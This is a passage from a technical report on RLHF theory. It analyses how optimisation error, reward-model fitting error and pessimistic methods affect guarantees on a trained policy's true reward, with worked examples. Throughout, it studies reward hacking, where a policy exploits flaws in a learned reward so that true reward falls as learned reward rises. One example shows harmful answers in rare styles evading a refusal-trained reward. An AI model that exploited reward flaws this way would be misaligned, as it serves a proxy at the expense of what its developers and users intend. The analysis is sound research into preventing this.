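Setting the comparator to π_r̂ in the general formula shows when an unfinished policy beats the finished one:

J(π̂) − J(π_r̂) = E_π_r̂[r̂ − r*] − E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − ε_opt.

Stopping early helps exactly when it reduces overrating by more than it increases ε_opt. With the flawed reward in the example, it reduces overrating by 0.306 and increases ε_opt by 0.038, for a net gain of about 0.27.

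A developer who stops for lack of compute gets this protection by accident. An upper bound that allows for ε_opt gets worse as ε_opt grows, even while the policy improves. The benefit also depends on the route the optimiser takes. The under-optimised policy in the table is an exact solution for a larger β, whereas a real run may reach the overrated responses early. A developer who wants the protection can raise β instead, which at least specifies the policy training should approach.

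Stopping early has some experimental support. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports training runs on Llama2-7B that were stopped using a detector of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the learned reward. On two datasets, the resulting models had higher win rates than models trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the win rates reflect its preferences and are only indirect evidence of people's. Stopping based on a detector also differs from stopping whenever the budget runs out.

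In the usual picture, true reward rises and then falls as optimisation continues. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes this pattern, although its own theory assumes that policy gradient converges to the closed-form optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for the stronger claim that true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation strength grows. The three-response example fits this claim, since true reward along the Gibbs policies of the flawed r̂ peaks at 0.5364 near β = 1, compared with 0.5360 for the reference, and then declines.

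But the true reward of a Gibbs policy can change direction more than once as β decreases. Suppose four responses have learned rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻¹⁰ : e⁻³⁰ : e⁻⁶⁰. The true reward is close to zero under the reference policy, and about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 1/15, 1/25 and 1/35. These numbers are extreme, but they show that the true reward can rise again after its first decline.

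### Why training curves do not show ε_opt

J_r̂(π̂) is easy to estimate by sampling responses from π̂ and averaging r̂ − β log(π̂/π_ref), which the training code can compute. The difference in this average between two checkpoints estimates how much ε_opt has fallen. The remaining ε_opt also depends on β log Z, where Z is a sum over all possible responses and has a different value for every prompt.

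Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) under π_ref, so it can be estimated by sampling from the reference policy. In the example with the flawed reward, the true ceiling β log Z is 0.615. But 100 reference samples have a 37% chance of missing the rare response, and the estimated ceiling is then about 0.552. Because a few rare responses can supply much of Z, the estimated ceiling tends to be too low, which makes the remaining ε_opt look too small.

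Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) develop better estimates in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method generates many partial responses in parallel and uses a learned prediction of the final reward to choose which to discard and which to copy. This gives lower bounds on log Z, and also upper bounds if an exact sample from the target distribution, here π_r̂, is available. Together, the bounds put a limit on how far a trained policy could be from its target. Zhao and colleagues propose using them to test PPO, which tends to drop some of the target's responses. However, getting the exact sample by rejection sampling, which takes 47 draws on average in the example, can take an astronomically large number for a language model.

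If the code clips r̂ at some maximum, that maximum is also a crude upper bound on β log Z and requires no extra computation.

### What a stalled run reveals

Suppose a PPO run on the flawed reward stalls at the policy (0.3614, 0.6386, 0.000001). Its J_r̂ is 0.551, so ε_opt is 0.064. If the policy is a softmax over one adjustable score per response, no partial derivative of the objective exceeds 0.0000014. There is a 99% chance that the rare response never appears in 10,000 samples. Both common responses have the same value of r̂ − β log(π̂/π_ref), as they would at the exact optimum, where this quantity is the same for every response. The exact optimum would produce the rare response 47% of the time, but a developer who does not know that this response exists would see nothing wrong in the samples.

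A small gradient is weak evidence that a policy is close to optimal. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a lower bound on the gradient, for an entropy-regularised objective, that grows with the square root of the remaining gap. But the bound also contains a factor that shrinks with the policy's smallest action probability, which is minute when each action is a whole response. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier analyses for treating policy optimisation as exact, and they give the optimisation error its own term. They bound this term by the size of the gradient, but only when the features of the training prompts cover the feature space well enough. The bound also divides by the smallest positive eigenvalues of a feature covariance matrix, which can be tiny if the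 policy has nearly stopped varying its responses. They assume that the true reward is known, and their bound does not establish how fast particular algorithms reduce ε_opt.

The J_r̂ that a stalled run has reached is a lower bound on the maximum. If a second run with the same r̂ and β reaches a value 0.05 higher on the same prompts, the first run's ε_opt was at least 0.05. If several runs stop at the same value, they may still be below the maximum, because they may all have missed the same rare responses.

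The stall is even weaker evidence about true reward. The stalled policy in the example has a true reward of 0.564, higher than any policy in the table, because training never found the response that r̂ overrates. A run can also stall at a policy with low true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a poor response whose learned reward is above the starting policy's average but below that of the best response. Such an error is too small to make the poor response the optimum, but it can keep policy gradient near that response for a long time and slow the rise in true reward. An error in r̂ can therefore cause a large ε_opt.

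*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true reward may start to fall before the learned reward stops improving. In the three-response example, true reward falls through most of the optimisation while J_r̂ rises from 0.544 to 0.615. Detecting the fall requires evidence that does not come from r̂, such as fresh human comparisons between checkpoints.

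## What an imperfectly fitted reward costs

The example with three responses started from a flawed r̂. In practice, the flaw comes from fitting r̂ to a finite number of labels with an optimiser that stops before the minimum. When the reward class contains r*, we can trace both sources of error from the training loss to the final policy. They enter the bound together under a square root, so a small excess loss loosens the bound far more than an equally small ε_opt.

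### From training loss to preference probabilities

Let L_n(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the n labels under reward r, and let the class contain N functions. For a given pair, r predicts that the first response wins with probability p, and the true probability is p*. A convenient measure of the disagreement is the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = (√p − √p*)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−p*))².

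Take a fixed r and one random labelled pair, and consider the square root of the likelihood ratio of r to r*. Its expected value is 1 − E[H²]/2. Over n independent pairs, the expected product of these square roots is therefore at most exp(−n·E[H²]/2), so a reward that predicts badly is exponentially unlikely to match the likelihood of r*. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the class then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

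E[H²] ≤ L_n(r) − L_n(r*) + 2·log(N/δ)/n.

Zhao and colleagues, whose fast rate for KL-regularised problems came up in the previous section, prove a version of this for the observed pairs. For infinite classes they replace N with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. They assume an exact maximum-likelihood oracle, but their proof uses it only to conclude that L_n(r̂) ≤ L_n(r*), which makes the difference in losses drop out. If the fit has excess loss ε_fit, the difference is at most ε_fit, and the bound becomes

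E[H²] ≤ ε_fit + 2·log(N/δ)/n.

This extension isn't in their paper, but it changes only one line.

The argument only requires r̂ to match the loss of r*, not to reach the minimum over the class. The minimum is usually slightly lower than the loss of r* because the best-fitting function also fits some of the noise. For a regular model with d parameters, the difference is about d/(2n) on average, or 0.0001 for 20 parameters and 100,000 pairs. Stopping that far above the minimum typically does not weaken this bound.

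### The flat ends of the sigmoid

The policy step needs accurate rewards, and accurate preference probabilities don't guarantee them. If rewards span a range R, reward differences lie between −R and R. The sigmoid is flattest at the ends of this interval, where its slope is 1/κ, with

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

Integrating along the sigmoid shows that the squared error in a reward difference is at most 5κ·H².

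Zhao and colleagues obtain a factor of e^R at this step, but their printed argument uses the plain difference p − p*, which requires squaring the slope and would give e^(2R). Their conclusion still holds, because comparing rewards directly with the squared Hellinger distance, H², recovers e^R up to a constant. H² gives the smaller factor because it is sensitive to the relative frequency of rare labels. At the reward gaps of 5 and 6 used earlier, labellers pick the worse response 0.67% and 0.25% of the time, a ratio of 2.7.

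### From the data to the policy

It remains to move from responses in the data to responses that the policies write. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that the comparator π and the trained policy π̂ each have a coverage coefficient of at most C. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two reward errors in the decomposition of the previous section gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 3.2·√( C·κ·( 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_fit ) ) + ε_opt.

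The bound adds the excess loss ε_fit to the statistical term inside the square root, where κ and C multiply it, and adds ε_opt outside the root with a coefficient of 1. Comparing the two errors requires care because ε_fit is measured in log-loss per pair and ε_opt in units of reward.

Take n = 100,000, log(N/δ) = 20 and C = 10, the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives the rare response in the earlier example with two responses. The bound, without ε_opt, is then:

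| Reward range R | κ | Exact fit | ε_fit = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 30 | 56 |

The bound in the last row is useless, since no policy can lose more than 10 units of reward. The constants are pessimistic in every row, so the ratios between bounds are more informative than their absolute values. An excess loss of 0.001 multiplies the bound by 1.87, the same effect as fitting exactly to about 28,600 pairs and discarding the rest. At R = 1, this excess loss adds 0.40 to the bound, whereas an ε_opt of 0.001 adds 0.001. If the excess loss stays at 0.001, collecting more labels lowers the bound at R = 1 only to 0.72, however large n becomes.

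An excess loss of 0.001 would be hard to see on a training curve. It is about 0.14% of log 2 (0.693), the loss of a model that guesses at random. The developer also doesn't know the minimum loss, which is needed to calculate the excess.

A small excess loss can lead to a much larger drop in true reward, so the square root is not just slack in the proof. Suppose the reference again gives a common response 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, but the rare one is now worse by 0.2. A fitted reward that puts the rare response 0.01 ahead has an expected loss only 0.00099 above that of r*, because only 18% of pairs contain one response of each kind, and labellers are nearly indifferent between them. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the rare response, so its true reward is 0.2 lower than if it always gave the common one, a drop about 200 times the excess loss.

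Evaluating a policy fixed in advance is easier than bounding the error of one the optimiser chose using r̂. In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) evaluate fixed policies for multi-step decisions with neural networks, and conclude that error from reward learning propagates only moderately and is not the bottleneck.

### A half-trained DPO policy

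A half-trained DPO policy is the exact Gibbs policy of its own implicit reward, so all of its error is reward-fitting error. The bound above therefore applies with ε_opt = 0 and ε_fit equal to the excess DPO loss, if the policy class contains the optimal policy.

For example, suppose the rare response has a reward higher by 1, as in the original two-response example, and β = 0.1. If a DPO run stops when its implicit reward puts the rare response ahead by only 0.5, the policy gives that response with probability 0.943 instead of 0.9996. Its expected DPO loss is 0.0047 above the minimum, and its regularised value is 0.023 below the optimum. If a PPO run with the correct reward stopped at the same policy, the same 0.023 shortfall would count as optimisation error (ε_opt) instead of reward error.

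The accounting still matters for guarantees because the DPO error depends on κ. A reward model can clip its output to a known range, but Zhao and colleagues note that DPO offers no such control. If β = 0.1 and a policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference's by an average of 0.1 per token over a 500-token response, that response has an implicit reward of 5. If another response to the same prompt has an implicit reward of −5, the difference is 10 and κ is about 22,000.

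### Fast rates and what they require

The bound so far does not use the KL penalty. In the example where the rare response is worse by 0.2, the Gibbs policy for the faulty reward at β = 0.1 has a regularised value only 0.013 below the optimum, even though the greedy policy loses 0.2. Halving the reward error reduces this shortfall to 0.0016.

This happens because the regularised objective is flat at its maximum π*. A small change of policy lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the change, and the Gibbs policy changes smoothly with the reward. Zhao and colleagues make this precise by writing the shortfall as a function of the reward error and showing that its derivative at zero error vanishes. Up to constants and a coverage factor, the shortfall is then at most

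κ·( 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_fit ) / β.

Their theorem gives the statistical part, and the ε_fit term comes from carrying the excess loss through as before. Without the square root, the statistical error falls as 1/n, but the excess loss is still multiplied by κ/β. With R = 1, β = 0.1 and the same n and log-complexity, the statistical part is 0.02 and an excess loss of 0.001 contributes 0.05.

The two-stage algorithm is designed to control the coverage factor, which could otherwise undermine the result. The first stage labels pairs of responses from π_ref, fits a reward to them and computes its Gibbs policy. The second stage labels pairs from that policy and refits the reward on all the data. If both fitted rewards are within β of the true reward on every response, up to a shift for each prompt, the relevant density ratio is at most e⁴, or about 55. The first stage needs on the order of D²·e^R·log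 N/β² pairs, where D² is the largest squared reward error on any single response relative to the average on the data. The second needs on the order of e^R·log N/(βε) pairs for a target gap of ε. With D² = 10, R = 1, β = 0.1 and log N = 20, and ignoring constants, each stage needs about 54,000 pairs for a gap of 0.01. Reducing the gap to 0.001 raises the second stage's requirement to about 540,000 pairs without changing the first's.

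Excess loss is dangerous in the first stage because the fitted reward has to be within β of the true reward everywhere. This requires an ε_fit below roughly β²/(D²κ), or 0.0002 in this example, regardless of the number of labels. If the errors reach 3β, the same argument gives a density ratio of e¹² (about 160,000) instead of e⁴.

The proof also relies on the exact Gibbs policy in two places. First, the formula for the shortfall replaces log(π̂/π_ref) with r̂/β − log Z, which is valid only if π̂ is the Gibbs policy of r̂. Second, the e⁴ bound used for data collection compares Gibbs policies with each other. If the optimised policy has dropped some good responses, the second stage will not sample them, so the density ratio for those responses can be infinite even when ε_opt is small.

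If data collection goes well and only the final policy is approximate, the fast rate holds only if ε_opt also shrinks like 1/n. Even when the fit is perfect, so that r̂ = r*, the true shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*) is exactly ε_opt. Any bound on the shortfall that covers this case must therefore be at least ε_opt, and if ε_opt is fixed, more labels cannot reduce the bound below it.

With n = 100,000 pairs, keeping ε_opt at the statistical level of 0.02 requires a KL divergence of 0.2 between the trained policy and the Gibbs policy of r̂, or 0.0004 per token on a 500-token response. With ten million pairs, keeping ε_opt at the corresponding statistical level requires 0.000004 per token. Beyond some sample size, a developer who cannot optimise that closely gains little from the fast rate.

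The same paper proves a lower bound that rules out a better dependence on the target gap ε. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) labels. The KL penalty therefore speeds up learning only when ε is small compared with β. In the paper's simulations, sampling in two stages does beat sampling from π_ref alone. But the simulations don't test approximate solvers, because the Gibbs policy can be calculated exactly with only five responses per prompt.

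### Low average error with high regret

These results bound the policy error when coverage is good. A worst-case analysis by Lukas, Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others (2025) shows what can happen when coverage is poor. They call a data distribution safe if every learned reward with average error at most ε, as a fraction of the reward range, leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level L. Regret is the shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the worst policy has regret 1. They assume the policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward, with or without a regulariser, but the reward need not exactly minimise any loss, so its error can come from few labels or from early stopping.

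Any distribution that gives every response positive probability is safe if the average error ε is small enough. Without regularisation, however, the ε that guarantees safety is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and L = 0.1, ε must be below about 7×10⁻⁸ to meet the condition. The condition is provably tight up to a factor of √2.

For a fixed ε, a learned reward can have average error below ε and still make a high-regret policy optimal. This can happen when the policy's responses have total probability below ε in the data, and the learned reward rates them as the best but equals the true reward everywhere else. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some style will be rare in the training data.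 If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no responses in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because it must give too little probability to the responses of at least one of these policies. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such styles are enough.

A regulariser does not remove the problem, but it lowers the data probability at which the construction works by a factor that depends on the regulariser and its weight. Their definition allows a learned reward to take any value, so the reward can always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Clipping the reward helps against the rarest responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a Gibbs policy can raise a response's probability from one in 10¹² to at most about one in 45 million. But it can raise a probability of one in 10,000 to 69% if the learned reward is 1 for that response and 0 for everything else. Such a mistake adds only about 0.0001 to the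 average error.

A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward function has low error on it, however unlikely training is to return that function. The result therefore describes what is possible at low error, not what training tends to produce. Lukas acknowledges this and leaves open how far these worst cases explain failures seen in practice.

### Bounds through the reward's parameters

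Another approach is to bound the error in the reward model's parameters instead of counting functions. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for smooth reward functions with d parameters. For linear rewards, without the optional ridge term, the parameter error is at most about κ·√(d/n), measured in a norm weighted by the directions that the data cover. For nonlinear rewards, under further conditions, the bound also tends to zero as n grows, whereas the earlier bound it improves on levelled off at a positive constant.

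They assume an exact minimiser of the training loss, and then an exact maximiser of the learned reward without a KL penalty. The proof needs the exact fit for the same comparison as before, L_n(r̂) ≤ L_n(r*). Allowing an excess loss of ε_fit adds a constant to their quadratic inequality for the linear case and a term of order √(κ·ε_fit) to the parameter error, so the dependence on ε_fit is again a square root. The statistical term has a factor of κ instead of √κ, which makes this bound weaker for rewards with a wide range.

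The bound also requires α > 0, where α is the smallest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix that averages the outer products of the reward gradients over the pairs. Each pair contributes a matrix of rank one, so α is zero whenever the model has more parameters than pairs. The bound therefore does not apply to a language-model reward model with billions of parameters trained on a hundred thousand comparisons.

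In small models, α can still guide data collection. Chen and colleagues fitted an 84-parameter reward to 100 comparisons from a simulated running robot, and it predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 comparisons chosen to increase α raised the accuracy to 96%, while adding 50 random ones raised it to 77%.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, also choose which comparisons to label, but they evaluate the choice by the regularised value of the final DPO policy. In their setting, the developer generates many responses per prompt, which is cheap, and pays for labels on only some of the pairs. They define the trained policy as the exact minimiser of the DPO loss and assume realizability. Their upper and lower bounds on the policy's shortfall match, and both depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix, which measures how precisely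 the labels determine the parameters in each direction.

A local calculation explains this form and shows what inexact training would add. Near the optimum, the shortfall is quadratic in the parameter error, as in the fast-rate argument. Statistical error is spread over all directions according to the inverse of the information matrix, so its contribution to the shortfall is a sum over directions divided by n. An optimiser that has not converged can leave all of its excess loss in one direction. In the worst case, this is the direction where the labels are least informative relative to its effect on the policy, and the contribution is ε_fit times the largest ratio of policy loss to training loss in any direction. Choosing pairs that inform such directions reduces both contributions, but ε_fit must still fall like 1/n for the shortfall to keep falling at that rate.

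## Pessimism with approximate solvers and approximate uncertainty

The bounds in the previous section need a coverage coefficient that accounts for both the trained policy and the comparator. Pessimism removes this requirement for the trained policy because it keeps that policy's estimated value no higher than its true value. An approximation that preserves this inequality only adds its own error to the bound, while one that breaks it makes the bound depend on the trained policy's coverage again.

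### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

For linear rewards with d features, the offline theorem of Xiong and colleagues covers both their penalty on the whole policy and their penalty on each response. The norm ‖v‖ is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the sum of the outer products of the n pairs' feature differences, plus a small ridge term. The penalty weight b is of order κ·√(d + log(1/δ)), plus a contribution from the ridge term.

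If v(π) is the policy's average feature vector minus the reference vector ν, the penalty on the whole policy is b·‖v(π)‖, and with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b·‖v(π)‖.

The penalty on each response is b·Γ(x, y), where Γ(x, y) = ‖φ(x, y) − ν‖, and the guarantee is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b·E_π[Γ] − β·KL(π‖π̂).

Each proof uses exact optimisation once, to compare the penalised value of π̂ with that of the comparator. If the penalised value of π̂ is ε_opt below the maximum, each bound grows by ε_opt. The KL term in the second bound also becomes KL(π‖π_r̂), where π_r̂ is the exact Gibbs policy of the penalised reward, not the trained policy. We derived these extensions for this report.

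Penalising the whole policy has a further advantage when ν is the average feature vector of π_ref. Then v(π_ref) = 0, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the exact solution is at least as good as the reference, however poor the coverage. The same algebra shows that an unfinished run's gain over π_ref in true regularised value is at least its gain in the penalised objective, so a run that starts at π_ref and raises the objective improves the policy even if it stalls far from the maximum. Penalising each response separately loses this guarantee, because Γ has a positive average under π_ref even though v(π_ref) is zero.

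An inexact likelihood fit requires a larger b, because b has to exceed the distance between the fitted and true parameters, measured with Σ. Expanding the loss to second order shows that an excess loss of ε_fit can increase this distance by √(2κ·n·ε_fit). With κ = 5.1, n = 100,000 and ε_fit = 0.001, the increase is about 32, whereas κ·√d is about 23 for 20 features. A developer who sets b for an exact fit would then use less than half the necessary penalty. The penalised reward could overrate the trained policy by as much as the missing part of b times E_π̂[Γ], the average uncertainty about that policy's responses.

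The DPO version of this algorithm adds b·(Γ(x, y⁺) − Γ(x, y⁻)) inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. As in ordinary DPO, a half-trained policy has ε_opt = 0. But adding b·Γ back to its implicit reward gives a reward with excess loss ε_fit, so b must grow as before. Stopping the DPO version early can therefore invalidate the penalty, whereas stopping PPO early on a valid penalised reward leaves an optimisation error of ε_opt.

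### When the penalty comes from an ensemble

For neural networks, developers often replace Γ with the disagreement among several reward models. Let r̄ be their mean, s their variance or standard deviation on a response, and c a weight. Putting r̂ = r̄ − c·s into the decomposition of the value gap gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̄ + c·s] + E_π̂[r̄ − r* − c·s] + ε_opt − β·KL(π‖π_r̂).

With a valid penalty, the second average cannot be positive, up to a constant shift that cancels against the first. The ensemble does not guarantee this, because c·s may be smaller than the error of the mean. If u is the amount by which r̄ − c·s exceeds r* on a response, and zero where it does not, the second average is at most √( C(π̂)·E_ref[u²] ), where E_ref is the average under π_ref, so the bound again depends on the coverage of the trained policy.

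This can happen with linear rewards. Gradient descent on the likelihood changes θ only along the feature differences in the data. If all the models start from the same θ and train on different subsamples, they agree exactly on any response whose features, measured from ν, are orthogonal to every difference in the data. The ensemble's penalty there is zero for every choice of c, although Γ is as large as it can be for features of that length. Neural networks also change their features during training, so their agreement is not exact, but reward models that start from the same pretrained model can share errors in the same way.

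A small disagreement between the models may not help much either. In the three-response example, if their estimates for the rare response have a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting the variance lowers its probability only from 47% to 45%. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to 25%, still far above its 1% probability under the reference policy.

An invalid penalty also makes the overrating depend on where the optimiser stopped, so a small ε_opt can again reduce performance by an amount of order √ε_opt, or stopping early can help by accident. The overrating is an average over the trained policy's responses, so it can be tested with fresh labels on those responses but not with comparisons held out from the original data.

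### Searching for the worst plausible reward

A confidence set avoids the need for an explicit penalty. Let the set contain every reward in the class whose training loss is close enough to the minimum that r* belongs to it with high probability. Define

V(π, r) = E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_base is the average under a baseline policy, and let V⁻(π) be the minimum of V(π, r) over the set. An exact solver returns the policy with the highest V⁻.

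Suppose instead that the inner solver, given a policy π, returns a reward in the set whose value Ṽ(π) is at most ε_in above V⁻(π). Suppose also that the outer solver returns a policy π̂ whose Ṽ is at most ε_out below the maximum. Then for any comparator π,

V(π̂, r*) ≥ V⁻(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) − ε_in ≥ Ṽ(π) − ε_out − ε_in ≥ V⁻(π) − ε_out − ε_in.

The shortfall J(π) − J(π̂) is therefore at most V(π, r*) − V⁻(π) + ε_in + ε_out. The first two terms measure only the uncertainty about the comparator, and both solver errors enter with a coefficient of 1. The bound assumes that the set contains r*, which can fail under misspecification.

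The inner error is harder to control than the outer error. An inner minimiser that stops before finding the worst plausible reward overestimates the policy's worst-case value. The outer maximiser favours policies with high estimates, including those for which the inner search failed. The derivation uses ε_in only at π̂, which the maximiser selects, so a small average error over policies is not enough. An inner error at the comparator does not weaken the guarantee, because it raises the score that π̂ has to match.

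In the example with two unseen responses, the rewards r₁ and r₂ fit the labels equally well, but r₁ gives a₂ reward 0 and r₂ gives it reward 1. An inner solver that always returns r₂ has no error on the policies that always answer a₀ or a₁. It has an error of 1 on the policy that always answers a₂, and an outer maximiser with a small β will choose that policy. If the inner solver never moves from the maximum-likelihood reward, the method is the ordinary one without pessimism.

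If the inner solver leaves the confidence set, it may return a value below V⁻. This is safe for π̂ but can make the method too pessimistic about the comparator, and the bound grows by that excess. A developer can test for a weak inner search by holding π̂ fixed and running the minimisation for longer. Any further fall in the value is a lower bound on ε_in. For linear rewards, the problem with π̂ fixed is convex, so a standard solver can find V⁻(π̂) itself.

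### A weighted search and its tolerance

The max–min objective of Liu and colleagues, w·V(π, r) + L(r), has a weight w instead of a hard limit on the average training loss L. They set β = 1/√n and

w = (1 + e^R)⁻²·√( 24·log(N/δ)/n ),

where R is the range of the reward and N is a covering number of the reward class. Their coverage coefficient, here written C′(π), is the largest ratio, for any reward in the class, between two errors in reward differences. One is the average error between the comparator's responses and the baseline's, and the other is the root-mean-square error on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the exact solution satisfies

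E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ [ √6·(1 + e^R)²·(C′(π)² + 1)·√log(N/δ) + 4·KL(π‖π_ref) ] / (4√n).

This guarantee is about true reward without a KL penalty. The proof uses the optimality of π̂ to compare its objective with the comparator's, then divides by w. The bound therefore grows by ε/w if the objective of π̂ is ε below the maximum, and an inner error at π̂ enters in the same way. Both extensions are derived here. Since w is of order 1/√n, ε must be of order 1/n to preserve the published rate.

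The division by w matters because the objective multiplies the reward part by w but not the log-loss part. An error of 0.01 in the reward part changes the objective by 0.01·w, and dividing by w gives back 0.01. An error in the log-loss part has no factor w to cancel. Liu and colleagues used w = 0.005 in their experiments, so a shortfall of 0.001 in the objective can lower the reward by 0.2. The requirement that the shortfall be of order 1/n applies when the loss is averaged over pairs. If the code multiplies the whole objective by n, so that the loss is a sum, the permitted shortfall is a constant.

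The published extension to new prompts also amplifies the solver error. When the comparator is the best policy for every prompt, the whole reward gap, including its ε/w term, can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio of new to old prompt density.

### Turning the search into one loss

What Liu and colleagues train is a single loss over policies, which they call regularized preference optimization (RPO):

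L_DPO(π)/n + w·β·E_base[ −log π(y|x) ].

This loss comes from swapping the maximum and minimum, which is valid when the reward class is compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any mixing proportion, the class contains a reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs for every policy. Because the swap makes the two optimal values equal and the KL penalty makes the best policy for each reward unique, the exact minimiser of the single loss also solves the max–min problem.

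An approximate minimiser needs a stricter tolerance than the max–min solver. Let π̄ be the exact max–min policy, and let π̂ have a single loss within ε of the minimum. Carrying ε through the published proof gives

w·β·KL(π̄‖π̂) ≤ ε.

By Pinsker's inequality, the true reward of π̂ is then at most R·√( ε/(2wβ) ) below that of π̄. Because w and β are both of order 1/√n, this derivation preserves the rate only if ε is of order 1/n².

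The stricter requirement is partly real. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label ranking a above b. Any policy with π(b) = 0 minimizes the DPO loss, so an exact DPO solution may give half its probability to c. With RPO's extra term, the exact solution always answers a.

But the policy that splits its probability equally between a and c has an RPO loss only w·β·log 2 above the minimum. With w = 0.005 and β = 0.01, the values in one of their experiments, this excess is 0.000035, while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. In the max–min objective with rewards between 0 and 1, the same policy is about 0.0025 below the optimum, which is 72 times the excess in RPO loss. In a similar example with bounded rewards, where the bad response is too rare to appear in the data, an excess of order 1/n can lower the reward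 by a constant amount however large n is.

The experiments do not measure how close training came to the minimum, but RPO kept the probability of preferred responses notably higher during training than DPO did. GPT-4 rated RPO's responses above DPO's 56% of the time for one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for another, using 150 test prompts for each. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so these comparisons alone are weak evidence of an improvement.

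### Why the swap needs convexity

Huang and colleagues' example with two unseen responses shows how the single loss can fail with a non-convex reward class even when training is exact. The class contains only two rewards, r₁ and r₂, which fit the data equally well. They also have the same Z and the same average under the baseline, so the supervised term is equal for both, whatever its weight.

The exact minimiser may therefore be the Gibbs policy of r₂. With n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, as in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, this policy answers a₂ more than 99.9% of the time, and its true reward is almost zero. The max–min solver evaluates each policy under both rewards and would choose a₀, with reward 0.5.

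Adding the average of r₁ and r₂ to the class fixes the example. The average has a smaller Z, so it has the lowest loss, and its Gibbs policy answers a₀ 99.8% of the time. A linear class with bounded parameters contains all such averages, but the rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex class. Liu and colleagues mention Lipschitz functions as another class for which the swap is valid, but this class is too large for their theorem to be useful. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, counted at a resolution of order 1/n. For Lipschitz functions, this logarithm grows at least as fast as n, so the bound does not shrink.

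Huang and colleagues find the failure surprising because XPO, which reverses the sign of the supervised term, needs no convexity. XPO can do without it because an optimistic learner maximises over both rewards and policies, and two maximisations can be done in either order.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses best-of-n sampling to simplify the search. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model. Each step draws several responses from a base policy (64 in the main experiments) and selects the one with the highest current reward. A gradient step then lowers the reward of the selected response relative to a reference response, while a second loss term keeps the reward model accurate on the preference labels.

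This removes one source of solver error. Among all best-of-64 policies with the same base policy, the one that selects by r has the highest average r. Sampling therefore solves the policy side exactly, and only the minimisation over rewards remains. For any comparator in this class of policies, the theorem of Xu and colleagues gives

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ (1 + e^R)²·(C′(π)² + 1)·√( 6·log(N/δ) ) / (4√n),

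which is the bound of Liu and colleagues without the KL term. The paper defines the label loss as a sum, but the weight of order √n in the theorem gives this rate only if the loss is an average.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the final reward r̂ is the most pessimistic choice against the final policy π̂, which minimising the best policy's score does not ensure. In the example with r₁ and r₂, both rewards have the same minimax score, so PET may return r₂. The corresponding policy selects a₂ whenever a₂ is among the draws, and r₁ is the more pessimistic reward against that policy. Liu and colleagues rule this out using convexity and the uniqueness that the KL penalty provides, but PET's theorem assumes neither.

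If the required property holds, an approximate reward minimiser only adds its error, because the objective is already in units of reward. The relevant error is again the one at π̂. Xu and colleagues train PET for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ and observe that the label loss stays about as low as the original model's, but this does not show that the search for a pessimistic reward was complete.

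Their strongest empirical result is for policies the theorem does not cover. They trained one-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and used another language model to compare the summaries with human ones. PPO without a KL penalty won 7.2% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model and 40.8% with the PET reward. PPO with a KL penalty and the ordinary reward won 40.2%, so pessimism mainly replaced the penalty and barely improved on it.

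The PPO policy trained on the PET reward had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference, while a best-of-64 policy can have a divergence of at most 3.2 from its base. PET therefore lowered rewards only on responses that 64 draws are likely to contain, and PPO moved the policy far beyond them. The result suggests that the lower rewards generalised to new responses in this task, but the theorem does not explain why.

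### Penalising the density ratio

Huang and colleagues instead implement pessimism by penalising the χ²-divergence from π_ref, which is the coverage coefficient C(π) up to constants. This requires neither a confidence set nor convexity. The two-stage version, χ²-RLHF, fits r̂ and then maximises E_π[r̂] − λ·C(π) for some weight λ.

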